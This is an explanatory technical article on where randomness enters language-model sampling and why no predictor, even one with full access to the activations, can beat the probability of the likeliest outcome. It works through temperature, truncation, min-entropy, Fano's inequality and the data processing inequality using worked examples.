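# Accuracy ceilings for forecasting randomly sampled language model outputs

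## Where does randomness enter a language model's output?

A language model writes text one token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure then usually picks one at random using these probabilities. Complete outputs sampled from the same prompt, called runs or rollouts, can therefore give different answers. This limits how accurately anyone can forecast a single answer, however well they understand the model. The limit matters for research that tries to predict a model's behavior from its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

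An agent is a language model whose output triggers actions, such as calling a tool. Suppose an agent given the same prompt many times picks option A in 70% of runs and option B in 30%. To work out how often someone who could read every activation inside the model without error could predict the pick, we first need to know where the pick becomes random.

A model's answers to the same prompt can split between options. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had several of Google's Gemini models act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, each with equal probability. They repeated the same prompt in 1,024 separate calls. Gemini-3.1 Pro chose server C in 70.0% of calls and server B in 29.7%, and almost never chose the other two. The standard error on the 70% is only about 1.4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the model's bias toward C.

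### From text to scores

Generation starts with the forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into a score for every possible next token. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, represents each token position by a vector of numbers and passes these vectors, called activations, through a stack of layers. Within a layer, the attention mechanism mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so the vector at the last position can reflect the whole text.

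The vector that comes out of the last layer at the last position, h, then produces the scores. The model holds a learned vector w and a learned constant b for each token i in the vocabulary, and computes

z_i = w_i · h + b_i

The score z_i, or logit, is high when h points in a similar direction to the token's learned vector. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a toy customer-support agent with only four possible next tokens, one for each action. If h is (1.0, 0.5) and the vector for "look up the order" is (2.0, 1.0) with a constant of zero, that action scores 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same calculation gives 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking for clarification and −1.0 for denying the request.

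None of the steps so far involves chance. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for the forward pass of a GPT-style model, and no line of it draws a random number. Some training methods randomly set activations to zero, but developers switch this off when the model is in use. Some models route each token through only a few of many specialized sub-networks, but this routing is normally a deterministic computation on the input. The same text and weights (the numbers a model learned in training) give the same activations and scores.

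### From scores to a drawn token

Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It includes a setting, the temperature T, which the operator of the model chooses:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to one. The effect of temperature is easiest to see in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, which equals exp((z_i − z_j) / T). Dividing by T magnifies the gaps between scores when T is low and shrinks them when T is high, without changing the tokens' ranking. Phuong and Hutter describe the same operation as raising each probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and then rescaling. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) counts temperature sampling among the most commonly used methods.

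The formula is undefined at T = 0. Software that accepts a temperature of zero usually treats it as a special case and uses greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random.

Many systems also cut off the unlikely tokens before drawing. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had found that text sampled from the full distribution tends toward incoherence, and they attributed this to the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are drawn too often. Top-p sampling sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities sum to at least p, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains. The size of the set varies from step to step, from a single token when one has nearly all the probability to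 perhaps a thousand when the probability is spread widely. Top-k sampling instead keeps a fixed number of tokens. Real systems often combine temperature, top-p and top-k. For the Qwen3 models, Gu and colleagues followed the recommended settings of T = 0.6, p = 0.95 and k = 20.

The table below shows how the settings affect the toy support agent. The first three columns of numbers come from Hydari and Iqbal, and the last applies top-p truncation to their probabilities at T = 1.

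| Next action | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 | 0.649 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 | 0.206 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 | 0.145 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 | 0 |

The sampler draws a token only after the probabilities are set. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then generates a random number u between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose segment contains u. At T = 1 without truncation, the token for looking up the order covers 0 to 0.637, and the token for escalating the case covers 0.637 to 0.839. With identical activations, a u of 0.5 therefore leads to a lookup and a u of 0.7 to an escalation.

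The system appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole procedure, including the forward pass, until it draws a token that marks the end. Current "reasoning" models produce the long working before their answers in the same way. An agent that generates a few hundred tokens of reasoning before it names an option has already made a few hundred draws, each of which could have changed the rest of the text.

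### What the activations can reveal about a draw

The random number used in sampling can be separated from the calculations that use it. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) treats the sampler as a deterministic function of the token probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) makes the same separation in a causal model of the whole generation process. In that model, the token probabilities at each step are a fixed function of the text so far, and the next token is a fixed function of those probabilities and a noise variable. The noise at each step is independent of the prompt and of the noise at every other step.

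If uₙ is the random number used to sample token n, the first token depends on the prompt and u₁, and the second depends on the prompt, u₁ and u₂. The activations from which the model computes the probabilities for token n therefore depend on the prompt and u₁ to uₙ₋₁, and on nothing else that varies. Since uₙ is independent of all of these, the activations contain no information about it. They do contain some information about the earlier draws, because the tokens those draws selected are now part of the text.

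The method used to draw tokens does not change the forecaster's uncertainty. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) add a separate noise value to each token's score and take the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. Once the noise values are fixed, they determine the entire text, but a forecaster who doesn't know them is as uncertain as one who doesn't know the single number u.

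The independence assumption in these models is mild because the code that generates random numbers normally takes no input from the network. The numbers are only pseudo-random, so anyone with the generator's seed could compute them in advance.

Deployed systems depart from the ideal case in other ways. Servers process many users' requests together, and Hydari and Iqbal explain that the batch size can change how the arithmetic rounds. The scores for one prompt can therefore shift slightly depending on who else is using the server, which is enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. An agent's tools can also return different data between runs. Neither effect comes from the sampler, and the derivations that follow assume both are absent.

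### Outcomes and their probabilities

Forecasts of an agent's behavior are seldom about its exact wording. They are about an outcome, which is a feature of the run such as the final answer or whether the agent calls a tool. An outcome need not correspond to any one token. As Gu and colleagues point out, "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the probability of that token is not the probability of either action. Defining an outcome also requires deciding which outputs count as the same. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, give the example of a model that names the capital of Scotland sometimes as "Edinburgh" and sometimes as "Edinborough". These are the same outcome if the analysis is about geography, but different outcomes if it is about spelling.

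Herbold and Lemmerich picture all possible outputs as a tree. Each branch adds one token and bears that token's probability given the text before it, so the probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities along its path. The outcome distribution collects these products by outcome:

q(y) = the sum of P(r) over all runs r whose outcome is y

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) uses "outcome distribution" in this sense, weighting each continuation's final answer by the continuation's probability. An outcome distribution always depends on the point in the text where the continuations start. It also assumes fixed sampling settings. Herbold and Lemmerich remark that changing the temperature in effect gives a different language model.

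A small tree shows how the 70/30 agent might come about. Suppose it first writes a reason, which concerns cost with probability 0.6 and speed with probability 0.4. After a reason about cost it picks A with probability 0.9, and after one about speed with probability 0.4. The total for A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. That is the figure at the end of the prompt. As soon as the agent has written its reason, the outcome distribution is either 90/10 or 40/60, and the original 70/30 no longer applies. (A token whose choice sharply changes the outcome distribution in this way is a forking token.)

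In rare cases, researchers can read the outcome distribution directly from the model's scores, without sampling. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit with no working beforehand, so the first token was the outcome. OLMo3-7B-Think, an open model with reasoning training, put 69.4% of its probability on the digit 3, while its base version put 13.2% there. This method is impractical for longer outputs because there are too many possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count up to about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of just 20 tokens. In practice, researchers sample a number of runs and use the observed frequencies as an estimate, which has sampling error.

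### Forecasts, entropy and what the predictor may know

A point forecast names one outcome, such as "this run will end in A", and is either right or wrong. A distributional forecast gives every outcome a probability, such as 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so a single run cannot show it to be right or wrong in the same sense.

How uncertain an outcome distribution is can be expressed in one number, its entropy. The surprise of an outcome with probability q is −log q, which is zero for a certainty and grows as the outcome becomes rarer. Entropy is the average surprise over many draws:

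H = −Σ q(y) log q(y)

Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats. One bit is about 0.693 nats. For the 70/30 agent, a pick of A has a surprise of 0.515 bits and a pick of B has 1.737 bits. The agent's entropy is the average surprise, 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.881 bits, or 0.611 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, so by this measure the agent is not much more predictable than a coin toss, despite its clear preference for A.

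This is the entropy of the outcome, not of the text. An agent that always picks A but words its reasons differently each time has an outcome entropy of zero, though its text may have many bits of entropy.

The predictor can use the model's weights, the prompt, the sampling settings, and all activations up to a stated moment, but not the random numbers still to come or the seed that would let it compute them. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) uses a similar setup, with the model and its sampling settings fixed and the seed varying from run to run. Its "point forecast" predicts the average activation across runs rather than a particular outcome. The predictor receives the activations from the prompt, up to the moment before the first token of the answer. A later moment would give it more information, as the reason about cost or speed did in the small tree.

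Within these rules, the weights and the text determine the probability of every branch, so a perfect predictor could in principle trace every branch of the tree and compute the exact outcome distribution. For the agent with two options, it would know at the end of the prompt that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, but it would have no further information about which option the agent will pick in the coming run.

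## Why can no predictor beat the probability of the likeliest outcome?

A predictor with perfect knowledge of the 70/30 agent must still predict A or B before the random draws that decide the outcome. If it always predicts A, it will be right in 70% of runs on average. No other way of using the activations does better. The proof assumes only that the sampler's future random numbers are independent of all the information available to the predictor.

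### The proof for one prompt

Once the prompt and the activations a that the model computes from it are fixed, the outcome Y of the coming run depends only on random numbers that the sampler has not yet generated, and its distribution is q(y). The predictor's forecast can depend on the activations in any way and can also use its own randomness, such as a coin toss between two options, so g(y) denotes the probability that the predictor names y. If the predictor always gives the same answer for the same activations, g(y) is 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest.

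The predictor's coin tosses have no connection with the sampler's random numbers. Given a, the forecast and the outcome are therefore independent, and the probability that both equal y is the product g(y)q(y). The chance of a correct forecast is the sum of these products over all outcomes:

P(forecast is correct | a) = Σ g(y) q(y)

Now let q_max be the largest of the probabilities q(y). Replacing every q(y) in the sum with q_max cannot make the sum smaller, and the g(y) add up to one, so

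Σ g(y) q(y) ≤ q_max Σ g(y) = q_max

A predictor that always names the likeliest outcome has a success rate of exactly q_max, so the limit is attainable. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, give the same proof for forecasts of the next state in a sequence, such as the next place a person visits. Their predictor sees the history of the sequence instead of activations, but the argument works for any information that is independent of the coming draws. The limit holds even for a predictor with unlimited computing power.

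The limit applies to the expected share of correct forecasts, so a lucky predictor can exceed it on a small test. Over 100 runs of the 70/30 agent, the score from always predicting A has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, so a score of 75% would not be surprising.

When A occurs in 70% of runs and B in 30%, a predictor that always names A is right 70% of the time. Naming A in a random 70% of cases and B in the other 30%, a strategy called probability matching, is right only 58% of the time, because the forecast and the outcome are both A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. More generally, a predictor that randomly names A with probability s and B otherwise is right with probability 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s, which is highest at s = 1. Naming B would raise accuracy only if the predictor could identify the runs that end in B,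 and nothing in the activations shows which runs those are.

Even an exact copy of the agent, run once, is a less accurate predictor than one that always predicts A. Suppose the copy has the same weights, prompt and settings but a different seed, and its output is used as the forecast. The agent and the copy each pick A in 70% of runs, independently of each other, so this is probability matching and scores 58%, while always predicting A scores 70%. Running the copy several times and forecasting its majority answer improves accuracy, because the majority answer is more likely to be A than a single answer is. The expected accuracy is about 61% with three runs and about 69% with 25.

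### Averaging over prompts

Tests of a predictor normally cover many prompts, each with its own activations and outcome distribution. The limit for the whole test is the average of the limits for the individual prompts, weighted by how often each one comes up:

accuracy ceiling = Σ P(a) max q(y | a)

The sum is over the possible activations a, and the maximum is over outcomes y. Xu and colleagues average over histories in the same way.

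To find the accuracy ceiling for a whole test, we take the probability of the likeliest outcome for each prompt and then average over the prompts. Suppose every run ends in A or B, and half the prompts lead to A with probability 0.7 while the other half lead to A with probability 0.2. The limits are 70% for the first half and 80% for the second, so the ceiling is 75%. Pooling the prompts first would give 55%, because A occurs in 45% of runs and B in 55%. This lower figure is the limit for a predictor that cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and a predictor has to distinguish them to gain any of the other 20 percentage points.

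### Which entropy fixes the ceiling

Distributions with lower entropy are generally easier to forecast. The accuracy ceiling can be calculated exactly from the min-entropy, but not from the more commonly used Shannon entropy.

The kind that works is min-entropy, which is the surprise of the likeliest outcome:

H_min = −log₂ q_max

Rearranging the formula gives a ceiling of 2^(−H_min). For the 70/30 agent, the min-entropy is 0.515 bits, the surprise when the agent picks A, and 2^(−0.515) is 0.70. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, state this relation as an identity. They also place min-entropy and the average surprise from the previous section, called Shannon entropy, in a single family, the Rényi entropies. Members of this family differ in how much weight they give to the likelier outcomes, and min-entropy is the extreme case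 in which only the likeliest outcome counts.

For a collection of prompts, the min-entropy given the activations is −log₂ of the accuracy ceiling, which is the average of the prompts' individual ceilings. Averaging the prompts' min-entropies instead gives a wrong answer. If half the prompts have only one possible outcome and half have two equally likely outcomes, the min-entropies are 0 and 1 bit. Their average of 0.5 bits would suggest a ceiling of 2^−0.5 ≈ 71%, but the true ceiling is (100% + 50%) / 2 = 75%. König, Renner and Schaffner (2008), in *The operational meaning of min- and max-entropy*, trace the importance of min-entropy in cryptography to the same link with guessing. It limits how many secret random bits one can extract from data that an adversary has partial knowledge about.

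Shannon entropy is an average over all the outcomes, so it also depends on how probability is spread among the outcomes that a good predictor never predicts. For example, an agent that picks among three options with probabilities of 81%, 9.5% and 9.5% has a Shannon entropy of 0.891 bits, slightly more than the 70/30 agent's 0.881 bits. Yet its accuracy ceiling is 81%, 11 percentage points higher. Splitting the remaining 19% between two outcomes adds about as much entropy as the favorite's higher probability removes.

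Shannon entropy is the lowest expected log loss a forecaster can achieve when forecasting probabilities. If the forecast is a single guess, entropy only narrows the best possible accuracy to a range.

### Fano's inequality

The upper end of that range comes from Fano's inequality, which dates from the early 1950s and limits how well anyone can guess an uncertain quantity. The bound depends on the Shannon entropy H and the number M of outcomes on the list.

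To derive it, take one prompt and write c for the probability of its likeliest outcome. Imagine learning the outcome in two steps. The first step reveals whether the likeliest outcome occurred. This is a yes-or-no matter with probabilities c and 1 − c, so its entropy is

h(c) = −c log₂ c − (1 − c) log₂ (1 − c)

If the answer is yes, nothing remains to learn. If it is no, which happens with probability 1 − c, a second step reveals which of the other M − 1 outcomes occurred. Let R be the entropy of that second step, calculated from the other outcomes' probabilities after rescaling them to add up to one. The entropy of the whole is the entropy of the first step plus the average entropy of the second:

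H = h(c) + (1 − c) R

So far this is exact. The inequality comes from replacing R with the largest value it could have. A distribution over M − 1 outcomes has most entropy when all of them are equally likely, and that entropy is log₂ (M − 1). Therefore

H ≤ h(c) + (1 − c) log₂ (M − 1)

Xu and colleagues describe the same step as flattening the distribution, which means keeping the probability of the most likely state and spreading the rest evenly over the others. As c rises from 1/M to 1, the right-hand side falls. If the entropy is H, c therefore cannot take any value that puts the right-hand side below H. The largest remaining c is Fano's upper bound on the ceiling.

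The bound is tight when all outcomes except the most likely one have equal probability. In the 81/9.5/9.5 case, h(0.81) is 0.701 bits, and the second step is a fair choice between two outcomes, which has an entropy of one bit. The total is 0.701 + 0.19 × 1 = 0.891 bits, which equals the entropy of the distribution. Fano's bound therefore equals the true ceiling of 81%.

Now suppose the list has three outcomes, with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%. The entropy is one bit. Solving h(c) + (1 − c) = 1 gives c ≈ 0.773, so Fano's inequality allows an accuracy of about 77%, although no predictor can be right more than half the time. The bound is too high because the derivation replaced R, which is zero here (if the outcome isn't A, it must be B), with a full bit. Taking the impossible outcome off the list makes M = 2, and the bound drops to the correct 50%.

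| Outcome probabilities | Shannon entropy (bits) | Min-entropy (bits) | Fano's upper bound | True ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.881 | 0.515 | 70% | 70% |
| 70/30/0 | 0.881 | 0.515 | 81% | 70% |
| 81/9.5/9.5 | 0.891 | 0.304 | 81% | 81% |
| 50/50/0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 77% | 50% |

This looseness matters for real agents because they often have options they almost never use. The Gemini-3.1 Pro patrol agent, for example, almost never chose two of its four servers. Its outcome entropy is about 0.91 bits, so Fano's inequality with M = 4 allows an accuracy of more than 83%, although the true ceiling is about 70%. The bound gets looser as the list of possible answers grows. At an entropy of 0.881 bits, a list of 1,001 possible answers raises it to about 94%.

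*Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) states Fano's inequality as an exact maximum. For a given error rate and number of outcomes, some distribution has the full entropy that the inequality allows. A tighter bound therefore requires knowing more about the distribution than its entropy and number of outcomes.

Averaging over prompts loosens the bound in another way. The right-hand side curves downward when plotted against c, so the average entropy over many prompts is at most the right-hand side's value at the average ceiling. Xu and colleagues use this to extend the bound to averages. The inequality still holds, but it is no longer exact even with two outcomes. In the example where half the prompts have a certain outcome and half are 50/50, the average entropy is 0.5 bits. Fano's inequality then gives an upper bound of 89%,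 while the true ceiling is 75%.

Shannon entropy also sets a lower limit on the ceiling. The error rate of the best guess is at most half the entropy in bits, according to a bound from several earlier researchers that Sason and Verdú list. An average entropy of 0.881 bits therefore guarantees a ceiling of at least 56%. A test has this minimum ceiling if 88.1% of its prompts are 50/50 and the rest are certain. With three possible outcomes, an average entropy of 0.881 bits is compatible with any ceiling from 56% to 81%.

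The best-known empirical use of Fano's inequality concerns human movement. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) analyzed three months of cell tower records from 45,000 mobile phone users. Given a user's past locations, the uncertainty about their location in the next hour was typically about 0.8 bits, from which they calculated an accuracy ceiling of about 93%. Later work corrected the figure in both directions. In *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) found that it mostly reflects people staying where they are. At a similar resolution in their own data, forecasting "no move" was right 88.3% of the time, against an upper bound of 95.5%, and the bound for predicting the next new location was 71.1%. Smith and colleagues, whose work Xu, Bi and colleagues review, counted only the places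 a person could reach in one step, which reduced the number of possible outcomes and lowered some estimates by more than 30%. In *On Predictability of Time Series*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2018) traced other inflated ceilings to an ambiguity in the original description, which had led researchers to estimate entropy with natural logarithms and then use it in a formula with base-2 logarithms. Matching the bases cut the average ceiling from 63% to 39% in one dataset on encounters between people. But in *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*, Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks whose accuracy exceeded the calculated limit on their datasets. They concluded that the usual way of estimating entropy, which relies on data compression, misses long-range patterns and therefore underestimates how predictable people are.

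Most of these difficulties come from estimating entropy from a single history that nobody can replay. But a researcher can run a language model many times from the same prompt and estimate q_max directly from the frequency of the most common outcome, without Fano's inequality. Small samples tend to overstate q_max. If an agent chooses each of two options with 50% probability, the more frequent option in ten runs accounts for about 62% of them on average.

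### The data processing inequality

The proof of the ceiling allows the predictor to process the activations however it likes. A general theorem, the data processing inequality, expresses the same idea in bits. It uses mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the outcome over the whole collection of prompts, and H(Y | A) is the average entropy that remains once the activations A are known. Suppose a probe, a small model trained to read a prediction off the activations, computes a forecast F from A and has no other access to the outcome. The data processing inequality is then

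I(F; Y) ≤ I(A; Y)

Once the activations A are known, the forecast F adds no information about the outcome Y, so A and F together contain exactly I(A; Y) bits about Y. F alone cannot contain more than A and F together, so it contains at most I(A; Y) bits about Y.

In the test that mixed 70/30 and 20/80 prompts, the outcome has 0.993 bits of entropy without the activations and an average of 0.802 bits given them. The activations therefore contain about 0.19 bits of information about the outcome. A larger probe or a better training method may come closer to extracting all of that information, but cannot extract more.

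Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, make a similar argument about recovering a speaker's intended meaning from a language model's activations. The words alone may not determine that meaning, and they use Fano's inequality to cap how accurately any decoder can recover it, however much text the model trained on. Their decoder lacks the context in which the speaker said the words, whereas a predictor of sampled outputs lacks the random numbers not yet drawn.

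Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses the data processing inequality for yet another question: how reliably can a model produce a particular target text? The target might be a reference answer on a benchmark, or the text a user had in mind. It can depend on context that is missing from the prompt, such as the user's taste. The model sees only the prompt X, computes an internal representation from it, and generates an output from that representation. Each step can lose information about the target Y but cannot add any. Majumdar defines a "reliability ceiling" as the share of the target's entropy that the prompt can resolve:

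R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

For a model of any size, the mutual information between its output and the target, divided by H(Y), is at most R*. A formal proof or a calculation has an R* of 1 because the prompt determines what counts as correct. R* is lower for a factual question that leaves out relevant details, though supplying them can raise it. Majumdar argues that for creative writing, part of the gap between R* and 1 is permanent because readers disagree about what is good. He illustrates this with benchmarks on which the leading models' scores have converged. The top scores are nearly perfect in mathematics but well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. This fits the theory, but shared weaknesses in current models could produce the same pattern.

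The same reasoning applies to forecasts of a model's output. Both limits hold for any kind of guesser, provided it has no access to whatever resolves the remaining uncertainty. In a proof about noisy benchmarks, Majumdar assumes the reference answer is drawn at random from the acceptable ones, independently of the model's answer. The chance that the two match is then the sum, over all answers, of the model's probability times the reference's probability, which is Σ g(y)q(y) with the model as the guesser.

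Values of R* cannot be used as accuracy ceilings, because R* is a share of information, not a probability of being right. In the test with 70/30 and 20/80 prompts, the corresponding share is 0.19 / 0.993, or about 19%, while the accuracy ceiling is 75%. With only the 70/30 prompt in the test, the activations are the same every time, so the share is zero, but always predicting A is right in 70% of runs. Mutual information also does not depend on which prediction goes with which outcome, so a predictor that gave B before every A and A before every B would have complete information about the outcome but never be right.

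Majumdar derives a bound on the probability of failure using an argument similar to Fano's, but the bound is not useful for an agent with two options. It subtracts at least one bit from the target's entropy, and a choice between two options has at most one bit of entropy.

The two ceilings also depend on different kinds of uncertainty, so one can be high when the other is low. An arithmetic problem has an R* of 1, but a model that samples its working may give the right answer in 70% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 30%, which limits the accuracy of forecasting its answer to 70%. A request for a poem has a low R*, but with greedy decoding the model writes the same poem every time, and a predictor with the weights can work out every word in advance.

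## What raises or lowers the ceiling?

The accuracy ceiling depends on the prompt, the sampling settings, which outputs count as the same outcome, and what information the predictor has about the random numbers. For example, if the 70/30 agent makes its choice in a single token, changing the temperature alone can move the ceiling to anywhere between 50% and 100%.

### Temperature and a single token

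Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. Suppose the agent writes either token A or token B, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at T = 1. The odds in favor of A are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the accuracy ceiling is 70%. At T = 0.5, squaring the odds gives 5.44, which raises the probability of A, and so the ceiling, to 5.44/6.44, or 84%. At T = 0.25 the ceiling is 97%. At T = 2 the odds fall to the square root of 2.33, and the ceiling drops to 60%.

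The same holds for a vocabulary of any size. If d_j is the gap between the top token's score and the score of token j, the top token's probability is

p_top = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−d_j / T))

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. Lowering T shrinks every term for which the gap is above zero, so the top token's probability rises toward one. The exception is an exact tie. Hydari and Iqbal point out that as T approaches zero, the probability spreads evenly over the tied tokens, whereas greedy decoding breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. With two tied tokens, the ceiling is therefore about 50% at a very low temperature and 100% at a temperature of exactly zero.

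Top-p and top-k truncation also raise the top token's probability or leave it unchanged, because they remove less likely tokens and redistribute their probability among the tokens that remain. The effect can be abrupt. For the 70/30 choice, a top-p setting of 0.71 keeps both tokens and changes nothing, while 0.70 removes B and makes the outcome certain.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how temperature affects whether a model refuses a harmful request. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 such requests five times at each of four temperatures, and another model labeled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For each request, Larsen computed the share of answers with the most common label, which is an estimate of q_max. The average share fell from 0.977 at T = 0 to 0.942 at T = 1. These figures somewhat overstate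 the true ceilings because each request was run only five times per temperature. The size and timing of the fall varied by model. The share for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.985 to 0.926, while the share for Qwen3-8B had fallen to 0.943 by T = 0.7 and then stayed level (0.945 at T = 1).

### Why cooling can change the best forecast

Most agents write something before they commit to an option, so the rule for single tokens doesn't apply to the decision. Suppose an agent's first token is "a" with probability 0.4, "b" with probability 0.3 or "c" with probability 0.3, and it always picks option A after "a" and option B after "b" or "c". At T = 1 the probability of B is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the best forecast is B and the ceiling is 60%. Greedy decoding always leads to A, because "a" is the most likely first token.

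At temperature T, the agent's odds of A against B are r = (0.4/0.3)^(1/T). The probability of A is r / (r + 2), because B and C each have a weight of 1 relative to A's weight of r.

| Temperature | Ceiling, one-token 70/30 choice | Probability of A, three-branch agent | Ceiling, three-branch agent | Best forecast, three-branch agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 37% | 63% | B |
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 60% | B |
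| 0.5 | 84% | 47% | 53% | B |
| 0.415 | 89% | 50% | 50% | either |
| 0.25 | 97% | 61% | 61% | A |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 90% | 90% | A |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | A |

The two options are equally likely when r = 2, which happens at T = ln(4/3) / ln 2 ≈ 0.415. Lowering the temperature from T = 1 therefore makes the agent harder to forecast at first, and the ceiling does not return to 60% until T is close to 0.25. Raising the temperature from T = 1 makes the agent slightly easier to forecast. At very high temperatures the three first tokens become equally likely, and since two of them lead to B, the ceiling approaches 67%.

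Truncation can also change which forecast is best. Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps a and only one of the tied tokens b and c. A's probability is then 0.4/0.7, or 57%, so A replaces B as the better forecast.

Running a model once at temperature zero can give a poor forecast of what it will do at temperature one. For the three-branch agent, that forecast is A, which is right in 40% of runs. A single run sampled at temperature one is a better forecast, matching the next run with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%. The majority answer of many sampled runs gets close to the ceiling of 60%. The gap between the temperature-zero forecast and the ceiling can approach 100 percentage points. If a has a probability of 2% and 98 other first tokens that lead to B have 1% each, the temperature-zero forecast is right 2% of the time, while the ceiling is 98%.

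Such extreme cases are unlikely in real models, and sometimes one greedy run is all a forecaster needs. If the answer is a single token and each option has only one token that expresses it, the greedy token is by definition the most likely outcome. Multiple-choice tests that a model answers without reasoning first come close to this. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that answers on several such benchmarks concentrate on the tokens A, B, C and D, and gives a condition under which greedy decoding is provably the best way to answer. There is no such guarantee when a model reasons at length before answering, so it is safer to sample several runs at the settings the forecast covers and count the outcomes.

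Lowering the temperature at each token differs from sharpening the distribution over complete texts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compares low-temperature sampling with the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete text to a power α and rescales. The power distribution weights a first token by raising the probability of each of its continuations to the power α and then adding the results. Low-temperature sampling with T = 1/α adds the probabilities first and then raises the total to the power α, which favors first tokens with many mediocre continuations over those with a single good one.

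In their example there are three possible texts, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*, with relative weights of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25, or probabilities of 44%, 28% and 28%. With α = 2, the power distribution weights *a* as the first token at 0.40² = 0.160 and *b* at 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so *a* is more likely. Low-temperature sampling weights *a* at 0.40² = 0.160 and *b* at (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.250, so *b* is more likely. Greedy decoding also starts with *b*, so it cannot produce *ab*, the most likely text.

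But the power distribution would not correct the greedy forecast for the three-branch agent. Each of that agent's first tokens has only one continuation, so the two ways of sharpening give the same result, and the likeliest complete text is the one that starts with a. The forecaster needs the likeliest outcome, which is B because two separate texts lead to it. Finding it requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to each outcome, which neither way of sharpening does.

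### Exact text and the decision it expresses

How outputs are grouped into outcomes can change the ceiling far more than temperature does. Suppose a model generates 500 tokens, and the likeliest token at each step has a probability of 0.95, whatever came before. The greedy text, which uses the likeliest token at every step, then has a probability of 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 in a trillion. Every other text of that length contains at least one token with a probability of 0.05 or less, so the greedy text is the likeliest, and its probability is the accuracy ceiling for forecasting the exact text. The ceiling is this low even though a run departs from the likeliest token only 25 times on average.

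Most of these departures will change only the wording. If one in a thousand changes the decision the text expresses, the decision stays the same throughout the 500 tokens with a probability of (1 − 0.05 × 0.001)⁵⁰⁰, or about 97.5%. The same model with the same settings thus has a ceiling of almost zero for its exact text and at least 97.5% for its decision.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the most probable text is the best output to choose only under a rule that treats every text except the exact right one as equally wrong. Over long texts, such a rule hardly distinguishes one guess from another, since practically every guess is wrong. An exact-match score for forecasts of long outputs has the same defect.

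Grouping texts into outcomes can never lower the ceiling. The group that contains the likeliest text is at least as probable as that text, and the likeliest group is at least as probable as that. Entropy, for its part, can never rise. If each run R belongs to exactly one outcome Y, then learning the run amounts to learning the outcome and then learning which of the runs with that outcome it was:

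H(R) = H(Y) + H(R | Y)

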